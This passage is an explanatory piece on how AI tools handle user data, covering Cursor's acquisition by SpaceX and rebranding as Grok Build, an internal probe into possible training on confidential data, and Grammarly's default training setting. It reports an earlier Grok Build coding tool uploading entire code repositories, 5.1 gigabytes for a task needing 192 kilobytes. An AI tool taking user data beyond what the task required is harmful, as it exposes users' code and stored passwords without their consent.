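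Cursor's users now also have to trust SpaceX, which completed its purchase of the company in August (Cursor, 2026). *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that the product became Grok Build at the end of November. The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* reports an internal investigation, which doesn't prove that any data reached SpaceX.

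Software can also send more data than users expect. In July, a security researcher found that an earlier SpaceX coding tool, also called Grok Build, was uploading entire code repositories. In one test it sent 5.1 gigabytes for a task that needed 192 kilobytes, according to Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026). The company promised to delete all the data it had received, but users may still have had to change any passwords in their files.

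The writing assistant Grammarly has a setting called "Product Improvement and Training", which is on by default for individual accounts and lets the company train its models on what the user writes. Only the account holder can turn it off, although an email thread also contains other people's words.
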